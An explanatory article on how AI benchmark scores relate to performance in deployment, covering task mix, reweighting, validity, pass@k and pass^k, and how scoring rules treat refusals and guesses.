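# How benchmark tasks and evaluation denominators relate to AI performance in deployment

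## What does a benchmark score measure?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, buyers and governments use benchmarks to compare AI models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave three language models written accounts of ten medical scenarios, and the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models to work through the same scenarios named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

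That trial imitated deployment under controlled conditions. Deployment means the use of a model by real people or organisations for their own purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between pre-release test results and real-world performance an "evaluation gap", and concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a model behaves in use.

### The parts of a score

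GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, illustrates the parts of a benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, examines it in detail. Each word problem is a task, meaning a piece of work with defined inputs and a condition for success. The prompt is the text given to the model, which consists of the problem and any instructions the evaluator adds about how to answer. An attempt is one run of the model at one task (engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, call this a "trial"). Output varies between runs, so careful evaluators run the model several times on each task. A grader then checks whether the output counts as a success. For GSM8K, the grader is a program that compares the answer with a stored one. For other benchmarks, it may be a person or another model with a marking guide.

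The sampling frame is the list or population from which a benchmark's makers draw their tasks, such as a bank of old exam papers or a month of user conversations. The task distribution is the share of each kind of task in a test or in real use. A single model can have several task distributions in deployment. Anthropic (2026) classified a million consumer conversations with Claude and a million transcripts from its API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. Computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third of the consumer conversations and nearly half of the API traffic, so no single benchmark can match both distributions.

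The score itself is a ratio:

score = number of successes ÷ denominator

The denominator is the count underneath, and in the simplest case it is the number of tasks. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of n tasks, and let yᵢ be 1 if the grader passes task i and 0 if not. Then

score = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, describe every evaluation as a table with a row for each system, a column for each task and a result in each cell. A system's score is the average of its row. They point out that the system is often a model plus its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps. A good scaffold can raise a mediocre model's score.

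A benchmark score depends on choices about which tasks to include, how to word them, what counts as a success, and what to divide the number of successes by.

Benchmark designers often choose tasks based on what is available. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took their tasks only from readily accessible datasets, and 38.2% used human exams or other pre-existing material. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

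A model capable of solving a task can still lose the mark because of how the prompt is worded or how the answer must be formatted. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the same review require output in a fixed structure such as JSON, a data format for software, and producing that structure is a small, separate skill. Prompts also suit some models better than others. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that an ill-fitting prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one. Evaluators may therefore tune the prompt for each model to find the limits of its ability, but they should hold the prompt fixed when they want to compare models on it.

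Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% judge success at least partly by exact match with a stored answer, and only 13.0% use human ratings at all.

The choice of denominator can change a benchmark result substantially. In an invented example, a model makes one attempt at each of 200 tasks, the grader passes 150, and ten of the 50 failures are software crashes that prevented any answer. The score is 75% if all 200 tasks count and 79% (150/190) if the crashes are excluded. If the 200 tasks are actually 50 jobs of four steps each, and a job is useful only if all four steps succeed, the job success rate depends on how the failures are distributed. It is 74% (37 of 50) if the failures fall in as few jobs as possible, and 0% if every job has one.

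Even with all four choices settled, a score can measure two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found pairs that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the model that did better on the benchmark might not do better on a new set of similar questions.

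Random sampling is the usual statistical justification for generalizing from a sample to a population, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used it even in part. For most of the rest, generalizing beyond the tested questions assumes that the chosen tasks are typical. Even if they are, the score generalizes only to similar test questions, not to deployment.

### Construct validity and external validity

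Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If a teacher reads out a spelling test in a noisy hall, the test also measures hearing, so a child with poor hearing will look like a poor speller.

Accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering benchmark for social bias, seems to depend partly on reasoning ability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in roughly the same order, but the ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. A plausible explanation is that choosing the right answer takes careful reading and inference, which stronger models do better whatever their biases. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the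 only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model.

Disagreement between rankings does not always mean that a benchmark is flawed, though. Two tests of "reasoning" can produce different rankings because one is bad, or because their designers defined the word in different but equally reasonable ways. Desai and colleagues accept this, and treat a weak correlation as a reason to examine the benchmarks more closely.

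External validity is the extent to which a result found under test conditions holds in other conditions. A car's official fuel consumption comes from a set laboratory routine on rollers. The test does measure fuel consumption, so it has construct validity, but a driver with a roof box and a hilly commute will burn more than the official figure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) applies both concepts to the use of International Mathematical Olympiad problems as an AI test. Construct validity depends on whether the problems capture all of reasoning, and only reasoning, while external validity depends on whether a model that excels at them also solves textbook linear algebra problems accurately when they are in a different format.

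A model's benchmark score can depend on how the model is accessed, even when the questions are identical. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API, where evaluators usually run benchmarks, and through the chat website, where most people use the models. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks and graded all the answers with the same pipeline. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on the website on average, and all seven systems did worse there.

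The differences varied widely around the average. On one benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on the website than through the API. On BBQ, GPT 5.3 Instant rose from 91.5% through the API to 93.9% on the website, overtaking GPT 5.4 Thinking. Across the nine benchmarks, the correlation between the API and website rankings of systems averaged only 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. Chat products put hidden instructions before every conversation, so Wang and colleagues tried adding publicly circulating versions of these to the API prompts. The average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, barely changed, going from 6.5 points to 6.4.

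Outsiders cannot confirm that a company serves the same version of a model by both routes, so some of the difference may come from different models. That weakens the comparison, but the published API score may still be a poor guide for a buyer who has nothing else to go on.

### Four sources of a gap

The simplest reason a benchmark score differs from performance in deployment is that the mix of tasks is different. A model that is strong on code and weak on tax will succeed more often on a benchmark made up mostly of coding tasks than on an accounting firm's work, even if its success rate on each kind of task is the same in both. If evaluators know the share of each kind of task in real use, they can recompute the score using those shares, which is called reweighting.

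Reweighting does not help when deployment involves the same kind of task under harder conditions. AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, is a popular source of benchmark questions, and Bean and colleagues note that its setters pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. The numbers in a company's accounts are not picked this way. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue more broadly that real tasks are underspecified and take place in open-ended settings, which a sealed test environment can only approximate. Conditions also include the technical set-up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) observes that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and how much computing the model may use per answer, and that products often differ from tests on all of these.

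A different marking standard can create a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness in deployment, even when the tasks and the output are the same. Coding benchmarks, for example, usually grade a solution by running the code and checking the results. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects cases where scores and usefulness diverge, including a study that found security vulnerabilities in about 40% of solutions generated by GitHub's Copilot, an early coding assistant. A grader that checks only whether the code works will pass many of those solutions. A score can also understate a model's usefulness. Anthropic's engineers describe a model that failed a test as written because it found a better solution for the user than the one the test's designers expected.

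The remaining source is people acting on the output. A benchmark normally stops when the model answers, but in deployment someone has to ask the question, read the reply, decide whether to believe it and act on it. Good answers can be lost at any of these steps, as they were in the medical trial. Experts can lose them too. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone.

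Results in use can also be better than benchmark results. METR, a research group, measures AI progress by the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a person. On its benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks of about two hours. Anthropic made the same calculation for real traffic, which came mainly from that model, and got about 3.5 hours for the API and about 19 hours for the consumer product.

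The 19-hour figure is much longer than the two-hour one, and Anthropic offers sensible reasons for the gap. Users break a long job into steps and correct the model as it goes, and they tend to bring jobs that they already expect to work. Because of this selection, the longer figure describes performance on the tasks people choose to hand over rather than ability on a fixed set. Claude itself also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so the two figures differ in their grader as well as their tasks.

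Benchmarks can also underestimate a model for mundane reasons. Errors in the answer key limit the score a model can achieve. An agent (a model that acts through software over many steps) may fail because it encounters a CAPTCHA or a request limit. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention after it lost track of some login credentials. Without that help, an automatic grader would probably have recorded a failure.

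### Why benchmarks use clean tasks

Clean tests can mislead in both directions, but evaluators still use them, mostly because real work is slow and expensive to run and mark. The app experiment cost about $1,000 for a single task, and Kapoor and colleagues give a figure of around $20,000 for an Anthropic project in which agents wrote a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run). At those prices, evaluators are unlikely to repeat such tests hundreds of times.

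Even a modest step towards realism, such as testing models through chat websites, can be slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the sites. At that pace, the 28,659 questions in their six general-ability benchmarks would take about 24 days. They used a condensed set of 858 questions instead, which takes about 17 hours.

Benchmark scores are noisier when they are based on fewer tasks. For a model that succeeds 75% of the time, the standard error of its score is about 4 points with 100 tasks and 1.4 points with 1,000. A three-point difference between two models is too small to distinguish from noise in the smaller test. Anthropic therefore advises developers to prefer many automatically graded questions, each with a slightly weaker signal, over a few graded by hand. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also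 recommends automated benchmarks to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but warns that such benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

Clean tasks also make results repeatable and comparisons fair. Another team can run the same questions with the same grader next year and see whether a new model does better. This is very hard when tasks involve live websites and human helpers, because the websites and the amount of help change between runs. Kapoor and colleagues, who argue for more testing on real tasks, concede that their method cannot cleanly rank models, because two runs of one agent can differ more than two different agents do.

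The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating marking pushes evaluators towards skills that a machine can score. A program can check the one right answer to a school mathematics problem in a fraction of a second, but a letter to an angry client has no stored answer to check against, and the client is best placed to mark it. The network recommends checking automatic marks against human judgement on a representative sample. Developers can also easily train models on any task that is specified precisely enough for a benchmark.

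## How does the mix of tasks change the score?

A model's overall score is the average of its success rates on different kinds of task, with each kind counted according to its share of the total:

score = Σ (share of kind k × success rate on kind k)

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the kinds". If the success rates stay the same and only the shares change between test and use, the score moves by

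change = Σ (share in use − share in test) × success rate

A hypothetical customer-service office is considering a model for three kinds of task: drafting routine replies, looking up account details and settling disputes.

| Kind of task | Success rate | Share in test | Share in use | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 95% | 60% | 20% | −38 points |
| Lookup | 80% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
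| Disputes | 40% | 10% | 50% | +16 points |
| Overall score | | 85% | 63% | −22 points |

The model's score falls from 85% to 63%, even though its success rate on each kind of task is unchanged. Forty percent of the tasks have shifted from drafting to disputes, where the success rate is 55 points lower, so the score drops by 0.4 × 55 = 22 points. If the model were equally good at all three kinds of task, changing the mix would not affect its score. With these success rates, the score can range from 40% (all disputes) to 95% (all drafting).

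Suppose real disputes are also harder than the ones in the test, and the model settles only 30% of them. The score drops again, to 58%. Of the total drop of 27 points, 22 come from the change in the mix of tasks and 5 from the harder disputes.

That split depends on the order of the calculation. If the mix of tasks stayed as it is in the test, harder disputes would lower the score by only one point, because disputes make up a tenth of the test. The change of mix would then account for the other 26 points. An evaluator who reports how much of a gap comes from the mix should therefore say which change they calculated first.

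### Reweighting

Reweighting a test score to match real use takes four steps:

1. List the kinds of task in deployment and estimate the share of each, for instance from usage records.
2. Sort the test tasks into the same kinds.
3. Work out the success rate for each kind separately.
4. Multiply each success rate by that kind's share in use, and add up the results.

Another way to get the same answer is to weight each test task by how common its type is in use compared with the test. Suppose the office's test has 200 tasks, and the model passes 114 of 120 drafting tasks, 48 of 60 lookups and 8 of 20 disputes. Disputes are five times as common in use as in the test, so each one counts five times. Drafting tasks are a third as common, so each counts as a third of a task. Lookups are equally common in both, so each counts once. The weighted successes come to 38 + 48 + 40 = 126 out of 200, or 63%.

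*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) applies this idea to coding tasks without using fixed categories. The method estimates how likely each prompt is to appear in an old benchmark and in a new one, then weights the old results accordingly. This predicts a model's score on the new benchmark without running any of its code.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The standard error rises from about 2.2 points for the original 85% to about 5.7 points for the reweighted 63%, because half of the new score depends on just 20 disputes. If the office built a new 200-task test to match its own mix, with 100 disputes, the standard error would be about 3 points.

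### Tasks that benchmarks leave out

Reweighting can't show the success rate on a kind of task that the test leaves out. If a fifth of the office's work were translation and the rest kept the mix above, the overall success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Narrowing that range would require adding translation tasks to the test.

Some common uses of AI seem to be missing from the usual benchmarks. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) compared the benchmarks that developers report with what people ask AI to do. Miller and Tang sorted job tasks from a study of 18,000 Danish workers into six capabilities, then checked these against Anthropic data linking more than four million Claude prompts to occupational tasks. They focused on the 100 most common tasks, which made up just over half of the prompts.

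Technical assistance, such as fixing code, was relevant to 65.1% of the usage examined. Reviewing work, such as checking a report for tone, was relevant to 58.9%, writing new content to 25.5%, summarising and finding information to 16.6% each, and structuring data, such as reformatting a reference list, to 4.0%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several capabilities.

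Developers' own benchmarks covered only technical assistance, finding information and summarising. A wider search found two suitable tests of writing, but no widely used benchmark for reviewing work or structuring data.

The gap for reviewing work is probably smaller than it looks. Miller and Tang assigned the capabilities by hand, and they count correcting errors in existing software, which coding benchmarks do test, as both technical assistance and reviewing work. Their survey of benchmarks also dates from the first half of 2025, so newer tests may have filled some of the gap. Because the categories overlap, an evaluator cannot use the percentages directly as weights.

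Comparing benchmarks with jobs can also reveal missing tasks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government database of occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management tasks made up 1.4% of the examples and legal tasks 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to specify and check.

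Employment is a debatable measure for this, though. Computing and mathematical tasks made up between a third and a half of the Claude traffic that Anthropic classified, so a coding-heavy benchmark is closer to how people use AI than to the jobs they do. But people may use AI less for legal work partly because models have been worse at it. A law firm deciding whether to adopt a model needs results on legal tasks, even if those tasks are rare in current traffic.

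### Differences inside a category and shares that move

The mix of tasks can also change within a category. Suppose half of the disputes in the office's test are simple billing errors, which the model settles 60% of the time, and half are contested claims, which it settles 20% of the time. Its average is 40%. If three-quarters of real disputes are contested, its success rate on disputes falls to 30%, the same drop that was attributed to harder conditions in the earlier example. Whether a drop counts as a change in mix or in conditions therefore depends partly on how finely the evaluator divides the tasks.

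Pass rates can vary widely within a category of tasks that look alike. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of AI agents for industrial maintenance in which the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors, even though the tasks had the same format. The average would be of little use to a factory with mostly motors.

Finer categories help, but each one contains fewer tasks. With only ten disputes of each type, the standard errors of the two success rates would be roughly 13 and 15 points. Real use also includes many rare tasks. In the data that Miller and Tang analysed, the 500 most common tasks covered just under 80% of prompts, and the remaining prompts were spread over more than 34,000 other tasks. No evaluator could test each of those separately, so some grouping is unavoidable.

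The mix of tasks also changes once people learn what a model does well. If the office's staff notice the failures and take back half of the disputes, the model's success rate on the remaining work rises from 63% to about 71%, even though the model hasn't changed. The rate can also fall if staff hand over harder cases after a good first month. Task shares measured during a pilot may be out of date within months, so an organisation that relies on a reweighted score needs to measure them again.

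### When a benchmark overstates performance in use

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), builds a theory of AI adoption around this problem. The title is economist Joshua Gans's name for AI performance that is uneven across tasks. The paper's main result is that a system's loss, meaning the average harm from its errors, is higher in deployment than on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation gives the system most often are the ones it handles worst.

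The customer-service office is an example, since disputes are half of its work and the model fails at 60% of them. But "uses most" has to mean "uses more than the benchmark does". If disputes made up 70% of the test and 50% of the work, they would still be the most common task and the one the model handles worst, but the test would understate how well the model does in use.

An earlier version from January 2026, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, sets out a mathematical model with these assumptions:

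- Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer varies along the line as a random walk, so the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart they are.
- The AI knows the correct answer at scattered points on the line. Between two known points it makes the best estimate it can from the answers on either side.
- Users' tasks fall evenly along the line, and users cannot see where the known points are.

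For a task between two known points, at distance a from one and b from the other, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b). This error is zero at the known points and largest midway between them. Its average over a gap of length X is X/6, so longer gaps have larger average errors.

Gans illustrates the effect with a bridge that has alternating 2-metre and 8-metre spans. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. A person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A benchmark that samples each gap equally is like the engineer's average, while users' experience is like the walker's, because more of their tasks fall in the long gaps.

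In general, the average error in use is 1 + CV² times the benchmark's, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. This factor is 1.36 for the bridge and 2 if the known points are scattered completely at random. Doubling the number of known points halves the error but leaves the factor unchanged, so a better model can have a much higher benchmark score and still do worse in use than on the benchmark.

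These assumptions guarantee that performance in use is never better than on the benchmark, which is too pessimistic as a general rule. If developers train hardest on popular tasks, the known points will be densest where most users are, and performance in use could be better than on the benchmark. The condition in the NBER paper is more useful because it allows performance in use to be either better or worse. However, it is a theoretical result and doesn't show how often real organisations get worse performance.

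An audit of an organisation's task mix is worth paying for only if the result could change its decision about adopting a system. In the office example, every possible mix gives a success rate between 40% and 95%. If the model pays for itself at a 30% success rate, the office can adopt it without an audit. If the model pays for itself only above 75%, the office would adopt it based on the benchmark score of 85% but reject it based on the audited figure of 63%.

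An audit can also show which improvements are worth making. Raising the success rate on disputes by ten points would add one point to the benchmark score but five points in use. Making drafting perfect would add three points to the benchmark score but only one in use. A vendor that wanted a better public score would work on drafting, even though the office would want it to work on disputes.

Gans recommends that providers publish scores for each category of task, so that organisations can reweight them. For cases where nobody knows what share of actual use each category makes up, Gans suggests in the January version reporting how widely error rates vary between categories, or the scores for the worst categories. A wide spread shows only that the average could be wrong for a particular user.

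### Does the best model stay the best?

Changing the mix of tasks can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a rival model succeeds at 85% of drafting tasks, 80% of lookups and 60% of disputes. It scores 81% on the office's test, behind the first model's 85%. When the tasks are weighted by their shares in actual use, it scores 71%, ahead of the first model's 63%. The ranking can reverse only if each model is better than the other at some kind of task.

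The choice of weights also affected who won a 2025 competition for industrial AI agents, which Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. The organisers weighted planning at 40% and execution at 60%. A team called Smart Maintenance Crew won with 57.0 points, and WaterLevel came second with 56.8. With equal weights, WaterLevel would have won by 57.3 to 56.9. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues tried 80 combinations of these weights and the scale of one minor scoring term, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

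*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) combines four benchmarks into one score and notes that no set of weights is right for everyone. Changing the weights changes parts of its ranking, especially when truthfulness counts for more.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues propose judging leaderboards by their predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between agents' rankings on the tested tasks and on new ones. They suggest three tests of increasing difficulty. The first splits a benchmark at random and compares the rankings on the two parts. The second ranks agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and checks whether the order holds for another kind, such as hydraulic pumps. The third rewords the tasks, renames the equipment or adds irrelevant details. They say their concern would be "moot" if the correlations reached 0.85.

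In support, they cite a study by Bandel and colleagues in which the rank correlations between six agent benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.32 would put about 61% of pairs of systems in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.85 they would agree on about 83%, so even the two most similar benchmarks would disagree on about one pair in six.

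Bandel and colleagues tested five agent architectures with five underlying models in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026). The choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of architecture, so rankings of models may be more stable than rankings of architectures.

The other main evidence comes from the same industrial competition. The organisers ranked teams on 11 public tasks and again on 11 hidden tasks involving unfamiliar kinds of equipment. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for planning (20 teams) and −0.13 for execution (13 teams).

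The execution result is weak evidence because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. With 11 tasks, one extra success raises a team's score by nine points, and the 13 teams had only five different public scores. Every team also had to use the same underlying model, so the entries differed only in their prompts or workflow code, and close competitors are hard to rank consistently on any test. The planning result is firmer, although the top of its confidence interval is at the 0.85 threshold.

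*Beyond Static Leaderboards* is a position paper, and the study it proposes has not been run. All its own examples come from industrial maintenance, and it has no data connecting rankings to results in deployed systems, such as how often operators override an agent. Its three tests would show whether a ranking holds on other test tasks, so a ranking could pass all three and still not hold in a real factory.

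### The case for a general benchmark

A general benchmark will rank models correctly for almost any mix of tasks if models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything. Much of the evidence suggests that abilities are correlated. In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

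This seems to extend to tests of paid work. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) on 12 benchmarks. Four were "economic" benchmarks, which imitate professional work or tasks that require tools. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. A statistical search for hidden factors behind the scores found one general factor and no separate one for economic work.

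Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, reached a similar conclusion from 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation between models on benchmarks they shared. Their method could predict a model's other scores from five benchmarks with a median error of 3.93 points. It also ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly on a given benchmark, allowing a five-point margin on the true scores.

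These results are good evidence that a general benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones, but weaker evidence that it can help a buyer choose between the leading models of the same month. A model from 2026 will beat one from 2020 on almost any test, so a dataset that contains both will show high correlations. Epoch AI warns of this in its own figures. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. The five-point margin used by Zeng and Papailiopoulos is also wide enough to hide mistakes between close rivals.

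Some evidence suggests that models have become more specialised. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The groups contained only eight and four models, respectively, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

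Zhu's larger dataset offers better evidence that a single number misses some differences between models. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. With the linear methods that fitted best, three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one did, but with a different family of methods, one factor predicted them better. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds a secondary pattern in scores after removing general capability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe that pattern as specific to the provider. If a buyer is comparing two companies' best models, which may have almost equal general capability, the secondary pattern could determine which one suits the work.

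A benchmark that matches the intended use can be a better guide than a general one. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests how well models understand images when they have to act on them. Its model rankings correlated at only 0.44 to 0.67 with three general benchmarks of visual reasoning, chart reading and science. Its spatial-planning section correlated at 0.895 with a separate interactive test of physical tasks, across 12 models. This is only one well-matched pair of benchmarks, but it suggests using general scores to shortlist models and tasks close to the real work to choose among them.

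High correlations between benchmarks also provide little evidence about performance on tasks that no benchmark covers. A model's skill at reviewing a colleague's report may well rise with its benchmark scores, but we can't confirm this from public data without a test of reviewing.

Even a perfect ranking would not show whether the best model is good enough for the customer-service office. If the first model beat every rival at all three kinds of task, it would top the leaderboard under any mix, but it would still fail at 37% of the office's work rather than the 15% expected from the test.

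## What should successes be divided by?

The customer-service office's 37% failure rate could mean that the model fails the same jobs however often staff retry them, or that it fails at random, so a second attempt usually works. Some of the failures might also be jobs the model declined rather than got wrong. The most useful denominator depends on what the office does when an attempt fails.

### One attempt or several

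Evaluators use two measures for repeated attempts at the same task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

At 70% per attempt, pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% and pass^3 is 0.7³ = 34.3%. A vendor could truthfully advertise either number.

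These formulas work for a single task, but they can give badly wrong results when applied to an average over many tasks. If a model always solves 70 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 30, its average is also 70%, but extra attempts don't change the result.

| | One attempt | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 70% of the time | 70% | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 70 tasks always succeed, 30 never do | 70% | 70% | 70% |

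Real models fall somewhere between these rows. Evaluators therefore need to run each task several times, calculate the measures for each task separately and then take the average. If a task has n runs and c of them succeed, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose a model succeeds on five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six. All 15 include a success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of them leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. That is a crude estimate for one task, but the errors tend to cancel out over many tasks.

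pass@k suits work where retries are cheap and someone, or some program, can recognise a good result. Otherwise the extra attempts are of little use. If the office generates three draft replies at 70% each and picks one at random, it still gets a good reply 70% of the time. A perfect checker would raise that to 97.3%. If the checker accepts every good draft but also a fifth of the bad ones, and the office sends the first draft that it accepts, the figure is 91%, and bad replies go out in 8% of cases.

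In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker objects that a large enough k makes almost anything look good. A twenty-sided die that "succeeds" when it lands on one particular face has a pass@100 of 99.4%. Brooker accepts the measure for simple tasks with reliable checking and no people involved, but thinks those cases are uncommon. Software with a thorough set of tests is probably the best example.

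The gap between the measures can also be small. In *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on 58 of 63 runs (92%) of tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once (95%). If each task had three runs, the unsolved task accounts for three of the five failures, and the other two fall on one or two tasks. That would leave 18 or 19 tasks (86% or 90%) that the model solved every time. If each run had independently had a 92% chance of success, the expected share of tasks solved all three times would have been only 78%.

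### Consistency on easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently AI models answer questions that most people find easy. They wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. For example, one question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

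The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Gaps between models were also larger. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 29.4 points on the strictest measure, compared with 6.6 points on single attempts.

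Random variation between runs explains only part of the drop. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of success on every run, it would succeed 16 times in a row only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its failures fell on a small number of questions, which it got wrong almost every time. Its pass@4 on individual questions was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, so asking again would hardly ever have helped. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half to answers that varied between runs.

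They conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because the models solved nearly every family at least once. This standard is lenient, since one success in 16 attempts counts as solving a family even if the model fails one of its four questions every time. It seems more accurate to say that GPT-6.2 Astra can't answer about a dozen of the questions.

The 86% figure probably understates how consistent these models are on ordinary easy questions. The set includes only questions that at least one model from a small panel failed at least once in four runs. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so the selection didn't target them directly, but it still favoured questions that models are more likely to get wrong.

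Nobody knows how people would do on the strict measure either. Four people answered one question from each family, once each, and were right 90.8% of the time on the final set. If mistakes were independent, a person with that accuracy would get four out of four questions right about 68% of the time. The participants had no calculators or other aids, and Kelly and colleagues attribute their errors to slips rather than unclear questions. So a score below 100% on the strict measure is not by itself evidence that a model is less reliable than a person.

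pass^k is the better measure for work that runs unattended, with k set to the number of times the work has to go right. A company that runs an automatic payroll check every week needs 52 successes to get through a year. At 99% per run, with independent failures, its chance of a clean year is 59%.

### Refusals and guesses

Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30. Its accuracy is 60% on all the questions (60/100) and 85.7% on the questions it answered (60/70).

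Accuracy per question suits a buyer who needs the model to handle everything, because declining a question is then as bad as answering it wrongly. If the buyer can send declined questions elsewhere, accuracy per answer is more suitable. For example, if the office's staff can take the 30 jobs in every 100 that the model declines, the number of wrong replies among the other 70 matters most.

The usual scoring rule gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so guessing can never lower a model's score. If the model in the example guessed at the 30 questions it had declined and got a fifth of them right, its score would rise from 60% to 66%. But its wrong answers would rise from 10 to 34, and the share of its answers that were right would fall from 85.7% to 66%. A developer who selects models by this score will tend to pick one that guesses.

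Evaluators can remove the incentive by taking off points for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn one point, a wrong answer lose m points and a refusal score zero. A model with probability p of being right then gains, on average,

p − (1 − p) × m

by answering. This is positive only when p is greater than m/(1 + m). If m is 1, answering pays only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and if m is 3, the threshold is 75%. With m at 1, the cautious model scores 60 − 10 = 50 and the guessing model scores 66 − 34 = 32, which reverses their order.

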